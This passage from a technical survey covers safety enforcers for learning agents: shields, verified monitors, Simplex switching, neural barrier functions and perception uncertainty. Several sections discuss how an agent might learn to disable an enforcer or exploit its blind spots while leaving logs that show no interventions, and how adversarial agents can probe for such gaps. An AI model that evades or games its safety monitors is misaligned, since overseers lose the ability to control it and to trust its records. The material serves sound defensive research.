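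More recent experiments address only parts of the question. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car that earned high returns, which suggests that a deep off-policy algorithm can adapt to an enforcer when it learns from proposed actions. The car had no way to disable its filter, so the experiment could not show whether it would have done so.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies overrides of drones whose policies have memory, and identifies work on modified actions as the closest formal match to its problem. An override also changes what such an agent later remembers, which the theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa do not cover. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how web agents built on six language models respond when the user adds to, revises or withdraws a request halfway through a task. The agents often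 failed to follow the new instructions and continued with outdated assumptions, but this doesn't show what an agent would learn from overrides during training.

A designer can test how a particular deep agent will respond by training it in a simulator that contains a way to disable or avoid the enforcer and counting how often the agent uses it. The test should use the same update rule, n-step setting and recorded actions as the real system, because a difference in any of these can reverse the result.

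## Proving that an enforcer meets its specification

The guarantees in the previous sections assume that the running enforcer matches its mathematical description. But a robot's motors receive the output of a chain of programs, and a mistake anywhere in that chain can let a forbidden action through, even if the specification and the environment model are both correct.

The table lists the parts of this chain and a fault each could contain. Most of the examples use the row of six cells with one-cell gusts.

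| Part | Possible fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis algorithm | It stops before its risk estimates are accurate | The shield permits an action that is too risky |
| Program for the algorithm | A loop over the safe cells ends one cell early | Cell 4 keeps all three actions |
| Stored shield | The script that loads the table shifts it by one row | In cell 3, the enforcer permits "right" |
| Compiler and arithmetic | A number grows too large for its memory slot and turns negative | A distance check always passes |
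| State translation | A position between cells 3 and 4 counts as cell 3 | The enforcer permits "stay" too close to the edge |
| Timing | The answer arrives after the deadline | The machine carries on with its last command |
| Fallback action | The enforcer replaces every forbidden action with "stay" | In cell 4, a gust carries the agent into cell 5 |

Ordinary testing can easily miss such faults. The fault in the last row does harm only if the agent proposes a forbidden action in cell 4 and the wind blows at that moment. A learning agent also makes these faults more dangerous, as it does gaps in the specification, because if a bug lets through an action that earns more reward, the agent will learn to repeat it.

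Users often write several of these parts themselves. Until 2026, users of the shield program Tempest had to write code to read its output table and connect it to their learning algorithm. The library that Pranger and Könighofer released that year does this for them, but users still supply the fallback rule and usually the state translation. The exception is the library's own grid worlds, where a program generates the environment model from the environment's own definition, so the two match by construction, but a real robot has no such definition.

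State translation is particularly suspect because a proof about the shield does not cover it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, argues more generally that a monitor is valid only if the representations it reads are correct, and that generating a monitor does not amount to runtime assurance.

### Checking the shield instead of the program

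Developers can gain confidence in a computed shield either by verifying the program that computes it, which only has to be done once, or by treating that program as untrusted and checking each shield it produces.

A single proof that a synthesis program is correct would cover every shield it produces, but these programs are large and keep changing. Tempest, for example, builds on Storm, a probabilistic model checker written in C++. Tempest's developers regularly merge Storm's updates into it, and each merge could invalidate a proof about the code.

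Checking the output is much easier. Suppose a program has produced the shield for the row of cells, and the agent starts in cell 0. The checker receives the claimed safe set (cells 0 to 4) and the table of permitted actions, and tests four things:

1. The safe set does not contain cell 5.
2. It contains the starting cell.
3. Every cell in it has at least one permitted action.
4. Every permitted action leads to a cell in the set, with and without wind.

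The shield permits 12 pairs of cell and action, each with two possible outcomes, so the last test takes 24 checks. The outcomes furthest to the right come from moving right in cell 2, staying in cell 3 and moving left in cell 4. In all three cases a gust leaves the agent in cell 4, which is in the set, so the shield passes.

As the first section showed, an agent behind a shield with these properties stays safe, no matter how the program found the shield or whether a person guessed it.

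The checker would find the loop error in the table above, because staying in cell 4 can lead to cell 5. It would also detect a backward computation that stopped too early. With two-cell gusts, for example, a program that stopped after one round would report cells 0 to 3 as safe. But moving left from cell 3 can end in cell 4, so cell 3 has no permitted action and the third test fails.

A shield that replaces forbidden actions needs a further test that each substitute is permitted. In the row of cells, the shield forbids "right" in cell 3 and both "stay" and "right" in cell 4, so there are three cases to check. Always substituting "stay" passes in cell 3 but fails in cell 4, where "stay" is forbidden.

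None of this shows that the shield is as permissive as possible. A table that permitted only "left" would pass with ten checks. To prove that the shield blocks nothing unnecessarily, the synthesis program would also have to supply evidence that each excluded state is dangerous, such as the round in which it marked the state as dangerous. The checker could then confirm that the state is itself unsafe or that every action from it could lead to a state marked in an earlier round.

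The checker has to read the same table that the enforcer uses. If it reads the original file and the loading script then shifts the rows, the check passes even though the enforcer is wrong. The checker also needs the right environment model.

### Checking risk values

The risk values that a probabilistic shield uses can be wrong. A common way to compute the risk over unlimited time starts with a risk of 1 in unsafe states and 0 everywhere else, then applies the risk formula repeatedly until the values barely change.

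Computed values can be far from correct even when they barely change from one round to the next. Suppose that in some state, whatever the agent does, each step leads to a violation with a probability of one in ten million, to permanent safety with the same probability, and otherwise back to the same state. The true risk of an eventual violation is one half. In its first round, the program raises its estimate of that risk from 0 to one in ten million. If it is set to stop when the change is below one in a million, it stops there and reports a risk five million times too small.

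Sound algorithms, such as those that Pranger and Könighofer added to Tempest, avoid this by also bounding their own error.

A checker can catch the error without repeating the computation. It applies the risk formula once to the reported values and rejects them if any value goes up. If p is one in ten million and v the reported risk, the condition in this example is

v ≥ p + (1 − 2p)v, or v ≥ 0.5.

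The reported value fails the check immediately. If a set of values passes, each value is at least as high as the true risk, so a shield that relies on those values can be too strict but not too lenient.

Checking is simpler than synthesis because a checker goes through the transitions once and does not have to search or decide when to stop. A programmer can write one in a few dozen lines, and a second programmer can write another independently. But a checker still has to visit every state. The safety-relevant part of Jansen and colleagues' PAC-MAN maze had about 10¹² states, and a table with one byte for each would take up about a terabyte. A car's position and speed can take any value in a range, so its states cannot be listed. The enforcer is then a formula, and its designer needs a proof that covers infinitely many states.

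### Monitors derived from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a formula from a safety proof. Fulton and Platzer's learning agent relies on monitors of this kind.

The method starts with a proof that every run of a model is safe. It then tests whether a step that a real machine has just taken, or is about to take, is one the model allows. If so, the proof applies to that step. Differential dynamic logic can express both the safety claim and the test, but in that form the test contains loops, choices and differential equations, which take too long to evaluate on a moving machine. A theorem prover therefore transforms the test into plain arithmetic. Each new formula is equivalent to the previous one or stricter, so the final monitor may raise a false alarm but never approves a measured step that the model excludes.

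Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank with a controller that sets the flow f, between −1 and 1 litre per second. If m is the tank's capacity, x the current level and ε the longest time between two decisions, the controller monitor checks that

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

If a tank has a capacity of 100 litres and contains 99, and decisions are two seconds apart, the enforcer allows an inflow of at most half a litre per second.

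An engineer could write this formula by hand, but the monitor for the tank's physical behaviour is harder to get right. It compares two successive measurements and checks that the level has changed by the flow multiplied by the elapsed time t. The model's program contains the instruction t := 0, and Mitsch and Platzer warn that an engineer may be tempted to copy this as the condition t = 0. The correct condition is 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, because the clock keeps running after the reset. It is also easy to forget that the level must be non-negative at both measurements, not just the later one.

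Because this physical check, the model monitor, reacts only after a deviation, Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which asks in advance whether a limited deviation could do harm before the next decision. Suppose the real inflow can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.1 litres per second. An inflow of 0.5 could then raise the level from 99 to

99 + 2 × 0.6 = 100.2 litres,

so the prediction monitor rejects it and the fallback takes over. It accepts 0.4. This goes some way towards solving the problem of surviving the first failure of a model, provided that the designer knows how large the deviation can be. If there is no limit on it, no monitor can guarantee safety between two measurements.

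Mitsch and Platzer prove that if a model has solvable equations, a constant bound on the disturbance and no nested loops, a program can always produce its monitors and decide whether they are correct. They applied the method to the water tank and to earlier models of cruise control, speed limits, train control and a ground robot. The safety proofs for these models ranged from 38 steps for the tank to 3,350 for the robot.

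Their tools have taken both approaches, checking a result afterwards and producing it in a trustworthy way. The first version used Mathematica to simplify its monitors, and because nobody had verified Mathematica, the theorem prover had to check the simplified monitors again. The later version does all the work inside the prover and produces a proof along with each monitor.

### From the proof to machine code

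A ModelPlex monitor is a formula about real numbers, but computers store numbers in a limited number of bits. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs down to machine code.

Their example is a robot that drives towards an obstacle. If d is the distance to the obstacle, V the robot's top speed and ε the longest time between two decisions, the robot may choose any speed up to V as long as

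d ≥ εV.

Otherwise it must stop. With a top speed of 25 cm per second and 0.22 seconds between decisions, the limit is 5.5 cm.

The robot's software measures speed in millimetres per second, time in milliseconds and distance in micrometres, so it computes εV as 220 × 250 = 55,000. A programmer who stored this as a signed 16-bit number, which can be at most 32,767, would typically get −10,536. Every distance is greater than that, so the enforcer would never stop the robot, even though the proof about real numbers would still be correct.

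VeriPhy, the tool the paper describes, uses 32-bit numbers and represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound. If a result is too large, the bound becomes infinite instead of negative. Because the exact value isn't known, a comparison can be true, false or unknown, and the enforcer executes the proposed action only if the check is true. For example, if the bounds on a distance are 5 and 6 cm, the check against 5.5 cm is unknown and the robot stops.

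The tool works in three stages:

1. It takes a model with a safety proof and generates a sandbox, a program that runs the untrusted controller, checks its decisions and substitutes the fallback when a check fails.
2. It reinterprets the sandbox's arithmetic in terms of bounds. Bohrer and colleagues prove that any check that comes out true in this arithmetic is also true of the real numbers.
3. It translates the sandbox into CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof, and compiles it to machine code.

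Bohrer and colleagues also checked the theorem prover's own results. The prover exports each proof, and a separate program, which they verified in a different prover, rechecks its steps. The proofs in the paper run to about 200,000 steps. They estimated that rechecking them inside the second prover would take days, so they compiled the checker. The compiled version took 6.5 seconds to check the robot example.

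### What remains to be trusted

VeriPhy's chain of proofs is unusually complete, but it does not remove the need for trust. Bohrer and colleagues list what they still assume, including:

- The cores of two theorem provers, about 12,000 lines of code, are sound.
- Their hand-made translation of definitions from one prover to the other is accurate.
- The programs that solve arithmetic problems for the proof are right.
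- The untrusted controller cannot overwrite the enforcer's memory.

They translated the definitions by hand because the available tool could not yet produce machine code. Hupel and Nipkow (2018) worked on the same kind of gap in *A Verified Compiler from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML*. The gap exists because users normally have to trust the code that theorem provers generate.

The sensors and motors also have to be trusted. The machine-code theorem assumes exact readings, but the robot's laser could be off by up to 3 cm. The model also assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the real one rolled on for about 2.5 cm. The researchers subtracted the stopping distance from the sensor reading and kept a safety margin of about 3 cm for the remaining uncertainty. These corrections are sensible but rest on measurements, and no proof would reveal a mistake in them.

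In the experiment, a deliberately faulty controller accelerated to full speed near the obstacle. The enforcer took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. A correct controller never triggered the controller monitor. Neither controller learned, but this matters little for the proof, which covers whatever the untrusted controller proposes. The test was small, with a slow robot and a single obstacle. Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, most of it spent reading the distance sensor, so the paper gives no separate figure for how long the checks took.

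The final theorem also guarantees safety only until the sandbox gives up control or exits. If the physical measurements no longer fit the model, the sandbox reports a violation and returns control to unverified code. It may also run out of memory and exit. The designer has to decide what the wheels do in either case.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains why a bad decision is easier to handle than physical behaviour that departs from the model. The enforcer can discard a decision before it reaches the motors, so the fallback starts from a state that the proof still covers, but it cannot undo a movement that has already happened. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* summarises later work by some of VeriPhy's developers, who used a new foundation based on games to make verified execution more robust and to support more kinds of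 models.

### Switching to a verified controller

Many engineers use the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s that is simpler than a shield or a derived monitor. An unverified advanced controller runs the machine, while a basic controller with a safety proof stands by. A switch transfers control to the basic controller when the machine gets close to a state from which it could no longer recover. The advanced controller can be a learning agent.

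The designer has to prove that the basic controller keeps the machine safe whenever it takes over in some region of states, and that the switch always acts before the machine leaves this region. In the row of cells, "always move left" is a suitable basic controller, since it keeps the agent in cells 0 to 4 whatever the wind does. The cautious-looking "always stay" is unsuitable because repeated gusts can push the agent into cell 5 from any starting point, so it does not guarantee safety in any region.

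Simplex requires less design work than a shield because the designer only has to prove one basic controller safe, rather than work out every safe action, but that controller may be much worse at the task. A shield corrects one action at a time and lets the agent choose whenever several actions are safe, whereas a Simplex switch may leave the basic controller in charge for a while, during which the agent learns nothing about the actions it proposes.

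According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), engineers use ModelPlex monitors much like a Simplex switch. But a program derives the monitors from the verified model, with a proof of correctness, and the monitors check the machine's physical behaviour as well as its controller.

In aviation, the same arrangement is called run-time assurance. The standard ASTM F3269 describes it for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. A dependable monitor watches the complex function and hands control to a dependable recovery function when the aircraft nears a limit. A design that follows the standard has a clear structure, with a few small parts that need strong evidence. The manufacturer still has to produce that evidence, and a compliant design can switch too late if the limit was miscalculated.

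### Answers that arrive late

An enforcer cannot halt the environment while it computes, as Könighofer and colleagues note in their survey. For example, when VeriPhy's robot is 6 cm from an obstacle, the enforcer correctly lets it continue at 25 cm per second, because the next decision should come within 0.22 seconds. If the computer pauses for 0.4 seconds, the robot could travel 10 cm and hit the obstacle. The physical monitor checks the elapsed time, but only after the pause, which may be too late to prevent the collision.

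The proof therefore assumes a limit on delays, which somebody has to establish for the actual computer. Bohrer and colleagues made delays more predictable by clearing unused memory at the end of every cycle, instead of letting the system do so at irregular moments. Even if a robot that makes five decisions per second misses only one deadline in 100,000, it will miss one about every five and a half hours.

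Large shields have to trade memory against time. A table computed in advance gives fast answers but can become huge. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that analyses the agent's next options while the agent is still carrying out its last decision. This avoids the table, but the analysis isn't guaranteed to finish in time. They recommend it only where the agent doesn't have to decide at every step and can safely wait if necessary. A robot in a corridor can usually wait, unlike an aircraft in flight.

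Delays can also come from the agent. A shield that only checks proposals does nothing if the agent proposes nothing, perhaps because its program has crashed. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) built shields that take time into account. In one example, a light must stay on for between one and five time units. The shield passes on the system's actions while there is time left, but once any further delay would make a violation unavoidable, it may act by itself, even if the system might still have acted in time. These shields can also guarantee that the system gets control back within a fixed time after an error. Turning such timed models into working code is a separate problem, however, especially alongside older, unverified software, as *From Timed Automata to Go* points out.

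A designer can reduce the harm from a late answer by having the motors execute the fallback unless an approved command arrives before the deadline. A crashed enforcer, a crashed agent and a slow computation then all have the same result, which the designer can analyse in advance. This works only if the fallback is safe in every state where a deadline might be missed, so the row of cells would need "left" as its fallback, not "stay".

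### Enforcers that conflict

A machine may have several enforcers, written by different teams for different hazards. Each can be correct and still make the others useless.

Suppose a second team learns that the agent would cut a cable by moving left from cell 4. The team computes a shield for the rule "never move left in cell 4". This shield always permits at least one action, since it allows staying and moving right in cell 4. The original shield permits only "left" in that cell. Each shield passes the checks for its own specification, but together they permit no action in cell 4.

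When two replacing shields run in sequence, the second determines the final action. Suppose the agent proposes "right" in cell 4. If the original shield acts first, it changes the action to "left". The cable shield then changes it to "stay", and a gust carries the agent into cell 5. In the opposite order, the agent avoids cell 5 but cuts the cable.

Combining the two original shields would let the agent enter cell 4, where no action is permitted. The designer can find this conflict by checking the combined table, but has to compute one shield for both rules to resolve it. This shield excludes cell 4 from the safe set, so it also forbids staying in cell 3 and moving right in cell 2. Nine permitted actions remain in cells 0 to 3, and the agent can always obey both rules.

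Sometimes no combined shield exists. Suppose the second rule is instead that the motor must rest for one step after every move to the left, so the agent can't move left twice in a row. The agent can easily follow this rule alone. But the wind may push it to the right at every step, and it can now cancel only every other push, so wherever it starts, it can't be sure of staying out of cell 5. The teams would have to weaken one of the rules, and it is far better to discover this during design than after the machine is running.

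Computing one shield for all agents soon becomes impractical as their number grows. If one drone's shield has 1,000 states, a joint shield can have a million states for two drones and 10³⁰ for ten. The survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes work that compares a single shield for all agents with several shields that each cover some of them, and that tries to correct as few agents as possible. Separate shields need some agreement about what the others will do, or two drones on a collision course may both swerve to the same side. Pranger and Könighofer mention a method that uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for each part relies on behaviour that the other parts guarantee. This keeps the computations small, but if one drone's enforcer fails, the proofs for the drones that relied on it no longer hold.

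## Enforcers with learned parts or uncertain inputs

The proofs in the previous section require an enforcer that can be written as a table or a formula. For many machines, nobody can compute the table or find the formula, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If a designer divides the range of each quantity into 50 steps, a system with six quantities has about 16 billion grid points, which a large computer can handle. Describing a drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation takes twelve quantities, which give about 2 × 10²⁰ grid points.

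Designers therefore train a neural network to estimate which states are safe. The network needs no grid, but its estimates can be wrong, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that an exact computation does. For example, the value-based filter of Oh and colleagues allowed some violations in the car tasks.

### Safety value functions

One thing a network can learn is a safety value function. The designer first chooses a function h(s) that measures how far state s is from a violation and is negative in unsafe states. The value V(s) is then the smallest margin the agent will ever have, starting from s, if it acts as safely as it can. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation it satisfies:

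V(s) = min { h(s), max V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a and the maximum runs over all actions. If wind or another disturbance can interfere, the equation uses its worst possible effect on the next state.

In the row of six cells with one-cell gusts, let h be 4.5 minus the cell number, except in cell 0, where it is 3.5 because a gust can push the agent into cell 1. The values for cells 0 to 5 are 3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The safe set consists of the cells with a value of at least zero. When a safety filter blocks an action, it executes the action with the highest value instead.

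To train the network, a program samples states, computes the difference between the two sides of the equation, and adjusts the weights to shrink it. According to *ConDR* (2026), such networks recover the exact value function only in the limit, as this difference goes to zero over the whole range of states. Real training always leaves some error, and its effect depends on which states it affects. If the network overestimates the value of cell 5 by 0.6, that value becomes 0.1 and the filter lets the agent move right from cell 4. If it underestimates the value of cell 4 by 0.6, the filter keeps the agent out of a safe cell, while an error of the same size in cell 1 does not affect the filter's decisions.

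*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports that networks of this kind produced accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. It also reports an application to a small racing car whose observations consist of more than 16,000 numbers. Accuracy on a benchmark does not prove that the value function is correct in every state.

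### Neural control barrier functions

A network can also learn a control barrier function B(x), the measure of the safety margin that Yang and colleagues used for their humanoid robot. The region where B is at least zero must contain no unsafe state. In addition, the agent must be able to stay in this region. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write the motion of the machine as f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. For every x in the region, some available command must satisfy

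∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The left-hand term is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin, so the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but may not shrink once it reaches zero.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall and can change its speed instantly. Let B be its distance from the wall in metres, and let α multiply that distance by 1 per second. The condition then limits the robot's speed in metres per second to B, so it can drive at up to 10 metres per second when it is 10 metres from the wall and 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away.

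For this robot, B is simple enough to write by hand. For a machine with complicated dynamics, a program trains a network to represent B, penalising it at sampled states where either of the two requirements fails. Many methods alternate training with a search for states where a requirement fails, and add any they find to the training data. However many states the program samples, infinitely many remain unchecked.

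### Proving a condition for every state

Both kinds of network lead to the same verification problem of proving that some expression F(x) is positive for every x in a region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how a leading tool does this in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The tool replaces each nonlinear step in the expression with straight lines guaranteed to lie above or below it. If the resulting lower bound on F is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool splits the region and tries again on each part.

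Suppose the tool has to prove that

F(x) = max(0, x) − x + 0.5

is positive for all x between −1 and 1. The term max(0, x) is a common building block of neural networks, and it is never below 0. Putting 0 in its place gives the bound 0.5 − x, which is −0.5 at x = 1 and so proves nothing. The tool therefore splits the region at 0. In the left half the term is exactly 0, so F is at least 0.5. In the right half it is exactly x, so F is 0.5 everywhere, and the proof is complete.

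A real network contains many such terms. The tool can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor, and it returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

Barrier functions are harder to verify than value functions because the condition contains the slope of the network as well as its output. Vertovec and colleagues extended the line method to slopes. On an old desktop graphics card, their program verified a network with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, while an older general-purpose solver took over ten minutes. It verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in about two and a half minutes, and the older solver did not finish within the time limit. Another network with only two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and required three million regions, so the difficulty depends on the control problem as well as the size of the network.

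Verification can also end without a result. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for counterexamples, retrains the network on them and occasionally attempts a full proof. Scattered counterexamples correct the network only near the states where they occur, so the procedure may need many rounds. Any further training invalidates an existing proof, so a filter that keeps learning along with the agent loses its verification at each update.

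### The largest verified systems

The largest verified systems have thousands of state variables, but they share a special property, monotonicity. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of coupled oscillators laid out like a European power grid. The network has 13,659 state variables, each representing one quantity, not one grid point. Certification took 13 minutes and 13,666 queries to a simulator. They also certified a motorway model with 1,000 variables.

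Their method requires monotone dynamics, in which raising one quantity now never lowers any quantity later. In road traffic, for instance, adding cars to one stretch now never reduces the number of cars elsewhere later. Raising a quantity in an unsafe state must also never make the state safe.

The row of cells is monotone, so starting further left can never leave the agent further right. If the agent moves left from cell 4 and a gust blows, it ends in cell 4. This one check proves, without checking the other cells, that an agent that always moves left stays in cells 0 to 4. Alavi and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and check only the extreme corners of each. By contrast, they tried two general methods on a population model, and both solved it with two variables but neither finished within 12 hours with three.

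A drone flying between two buildings is not a monotone system, because moving away from one building brings it closer to the other. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be part of a larger monotone one, but a proof for the larger system may be too conservative to be useful. The proofs also assume that the simulator's outputs are correct.

If the method's certificate treats the inputs as disturbances, it holds for all of them and so covers whatever a learning agent does with those inputs. If it instead certifies a particular trained controller, that controller could serve as the basic controller in a Simplex design, but the certificate does not show which of the agent's own actions are safe.

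### When the enforcer misreads the state

All these proofs concern the true state, but the enforcer acts on sensor readings, which can be wrong. A vision system may label a cable as sky, for example. In the row of cells, if the agent is in cell 4 but a camera places it in cell 3, even a correct shield permits "stay", and the next gust carries the agent into cell 5.

An enforcer can allow for this by keeping track of every state the agent might be in. Carr and colleagues' shield for the maze of traps keeps a list of possible states, without probabilities. This is safe, but if a camera could mistake any cell for any other, even rarely, its reports would never shorten the list. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found such shields too conservative to use on some problems. Their own shield uses probabilities, but only as precisely as the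 data justify.

The method starts with a shield designed for perfect perception and a set of labelled examples. For each true state, a program counts how often the vision system gave each possible report and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for that report's probability, as in the robust shields described earlier. The enforcer then keeps a range of beliefs, each of which assigns a probability to every state. It permits an action only if, under every belief in the range, the perfect-perception shield would permit that action with at least a chosen probability.

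The numbers of a worked example in their paper fit a robot that wants to drive through a doorway. Before looking, it puts the probability that the doorway is clear between 0.4 and 0.6. Its camera reports "clear" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the doorway is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is blocked. After a report of "clear", the lowest justified probability that it really is clear is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

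and the highest is 0.87. An enforcer that requires 0.5 lets the robot through, and one that requires 0.6 does not.

Computing the exact range of beliefs soon becomes intractable, so the enforcer uses a simpler range that always contains the exact one. In four case studies, including aircraft taxiing, the method and its variants improved safety over earlier shields. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a variant based on sampling handled larger models but lost the guarantee.

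### Conformal prediction and a changing agent

Conformal prediction is a simpler way to express uncertainty about perception. The vision system outputs a set of possible states instead of a single one. A program uses labelled calibration images to make the sets large enough to contain the true state with a given probability, such as 95%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a shield that permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. In the row-of-cells example, if the camera returns "3 or 4", the shield permits only "left".

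They tested the method on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft on a taxiway, with 15 combinations of position and heading. Higher confidence meant fewer failures but larger sets of states, and a large set may leave no action that is safe in all its states. At 95% confidence, the robot completed its runs more often than with an ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

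The 95% is an average over the kind of data used for calibration, and it holds only if the new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that both come from the same distribution. A learning agent breaks this assumption by changing where it goes. Suppose the camera's set misses the true cell 21% of the time in cell 4 and 1% of the time elsewhere. For an agent that spends a fifth of its time in cell 4, the average miss rate is

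0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.05.

If the agent then learns to spend four fifths of its time there, the rate rises to 17%, although the camera has not changed. Adding the shield also changes where the agent goes. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on images from random positions and left open whether the guarantee still holds once the shield acts. They suggest repeatedly collecting new images with the shield on and recalibrating.

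The intervals of Scarbro and Mangal are less fragile because they describe the error rate in each state separately, and this rate does not depend on how often the agent visits the state. The rate can still change with the agent's behavior, because each of the 15 taxiway states covers a range of positions and angles. An agent that learns to take corners faster may also produce blurred images that the calibration data did not contain. Fog changes the error rates whatever the agent does.

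### When the agent's errors and the enforcer's coincide

A designer who knows that the enforcer is imperfect may still expect two imperfect components to be safe together. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 steps, and the enforcer misses one in 100 of these. The failure rate is

P(unsafe proposal) × P(miss, given an unsafe proposal) = 0.001 × 0.01,

or one failure in 100,000 steps. A robot that makes ten decisions per second would fail about once every 2.8 hours.

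The 1% is not a fixed property of the enforcer, because it depends on which unsafe actions the agent proposes. Training changes these, and the result depends on what the agent learns:

| Agent | Unsafe proposals | Share missed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 1 in 1,000 steps | 1% | 1 in 100,000 steps |
| Has learned to avoid blocked actions | 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Has learned to use the enforcer's blind spot | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

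An agent that only learns to avoid being blocked, perhaps because interventions are penalized, is no more dangerous than before. The enforcer no longer has anything to block, since the only unsafe actions the agent still takes are those the enforcer misses. If one of these actions earns more reward than the safe alternatives, the agent will learn to repeat it, and the robot fails every 100 seconds. The rate could be higher than one in 1,000, since the agent may end up taking the action whenever it can. The enforcer's log shows no interventions for either retrained agent, so the designer cannot use it to tell which one they have.

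It is uncertain how strong this effect is in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that monitoring use different techniques from training, because a monitor is meant to catch failures that training missed. It accepts that development can in principle make a monitor less useful by optimising against it, but considers this effect probably minor and outweighed by the benefits. That is plausible when developers act only occasionally on what a monitor finds. But a reinforcement learner behind an enforcer gets feedback at every step, so gaps in the enforcer's coverage are much more likely to shape what it learns.

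Developers can produce the same pattern by hand. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends retraining a vision system on the images a monitor has flagged as unsafe. Retraining should make the system safer, but it removes the errors the monitor catches and leaves those it misses, so the monitor's old detection rate no longer applies.

### Testing an agent that keeps changing

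Tests on an earlier version of the agent therefore don't show how the enforcer handles the current version's proposals. The designer can freeze the current version and test it together with the enforcer, but the result applies only to that version. By the calculation for failure-free trials, the designer needs about 300,000 steps without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the pair fails less than once in 100,000 steps. At ten decisions per second, this takes just over eight hours.

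Repeated testing also weakens the conclusion. A version that is slightly too dangerous passes such a test about 5% of the time. If a designer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass below 5%, each test must be about twice as long.

For worst-case testing, the designer can train a separate agent in a simulator and reward it only for getting unsafe actions past the enforcer. The real agent might also find any blind spot that this agent finds. If this agent finds none, some may still exist, but the real agent is less likely to find them because it has another task to learn.

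A proof is better where one is available, because a verified enforcer catches every unsafe action the agent proposes as long as its assumptions hold. *GUARDIAN* (2026) extends part of this guarantee to perception. It gives a safety filter verified bounds on a vision network's output for every input in a given range. These bounds don't depend on how often the agent visits a state, but they apply only if the real images fall within that range.

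Simple backup rules help for a similar reason. A rule such as "stop if the distance sensor reads less than half a metre" is short enough to verify by the methods of the previous section, and it doesn't share the vision system's mistakes. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) mentions two typical fallbacks, an emergency stop and a less efficient but trustworthy component. A speed limit also helps, because it reduces collision damage whichever component failed. Backup rules cover only hazards that somebody can describe simply. A second learned enforcer trained on the same data would be a poor substitute, since it may well have the same blind spots as the first.

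### Monitors that predict violations

Some researchers train a network or another statistical model to predict violations without computing a safe set. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) is an early example for reinforcement learning. It observes the agent's value estimates Q(s, a), groups similar ones, and uses a collection of decision trees to estimate the probability that the current episode will end in a violation. It raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for this probability exceeds one half.

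Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on 1,000 episodes of each of three tasks:

| Task | Violations predicted | Missed | False alarms in safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 0% | 1% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 32% | 4.8% |

The alarms on the first two tasks came early, with more than two thirds of the episode still to run on average. On the highway, the monitor missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false (46 of 86). When it raised an alarm, about three steps were left on average, and sometimes only one. The researchers let every episode run to its end, so the tests don't show how many violations an intervention would have prevented.

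The monitor also learned from the value estimates of one trained agent. If that agent keeps learning, its estimates change, and the patterns that used to precede a violation may no longer precede one.

False alarms remain a problem for newer monitors. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measuring a monitor by the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability it causes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Two monitors together reduced the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127 but lowered availability by 0.275. Much of that loss can come from a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, such as foggy ones, even when the vision system reads them correctly.

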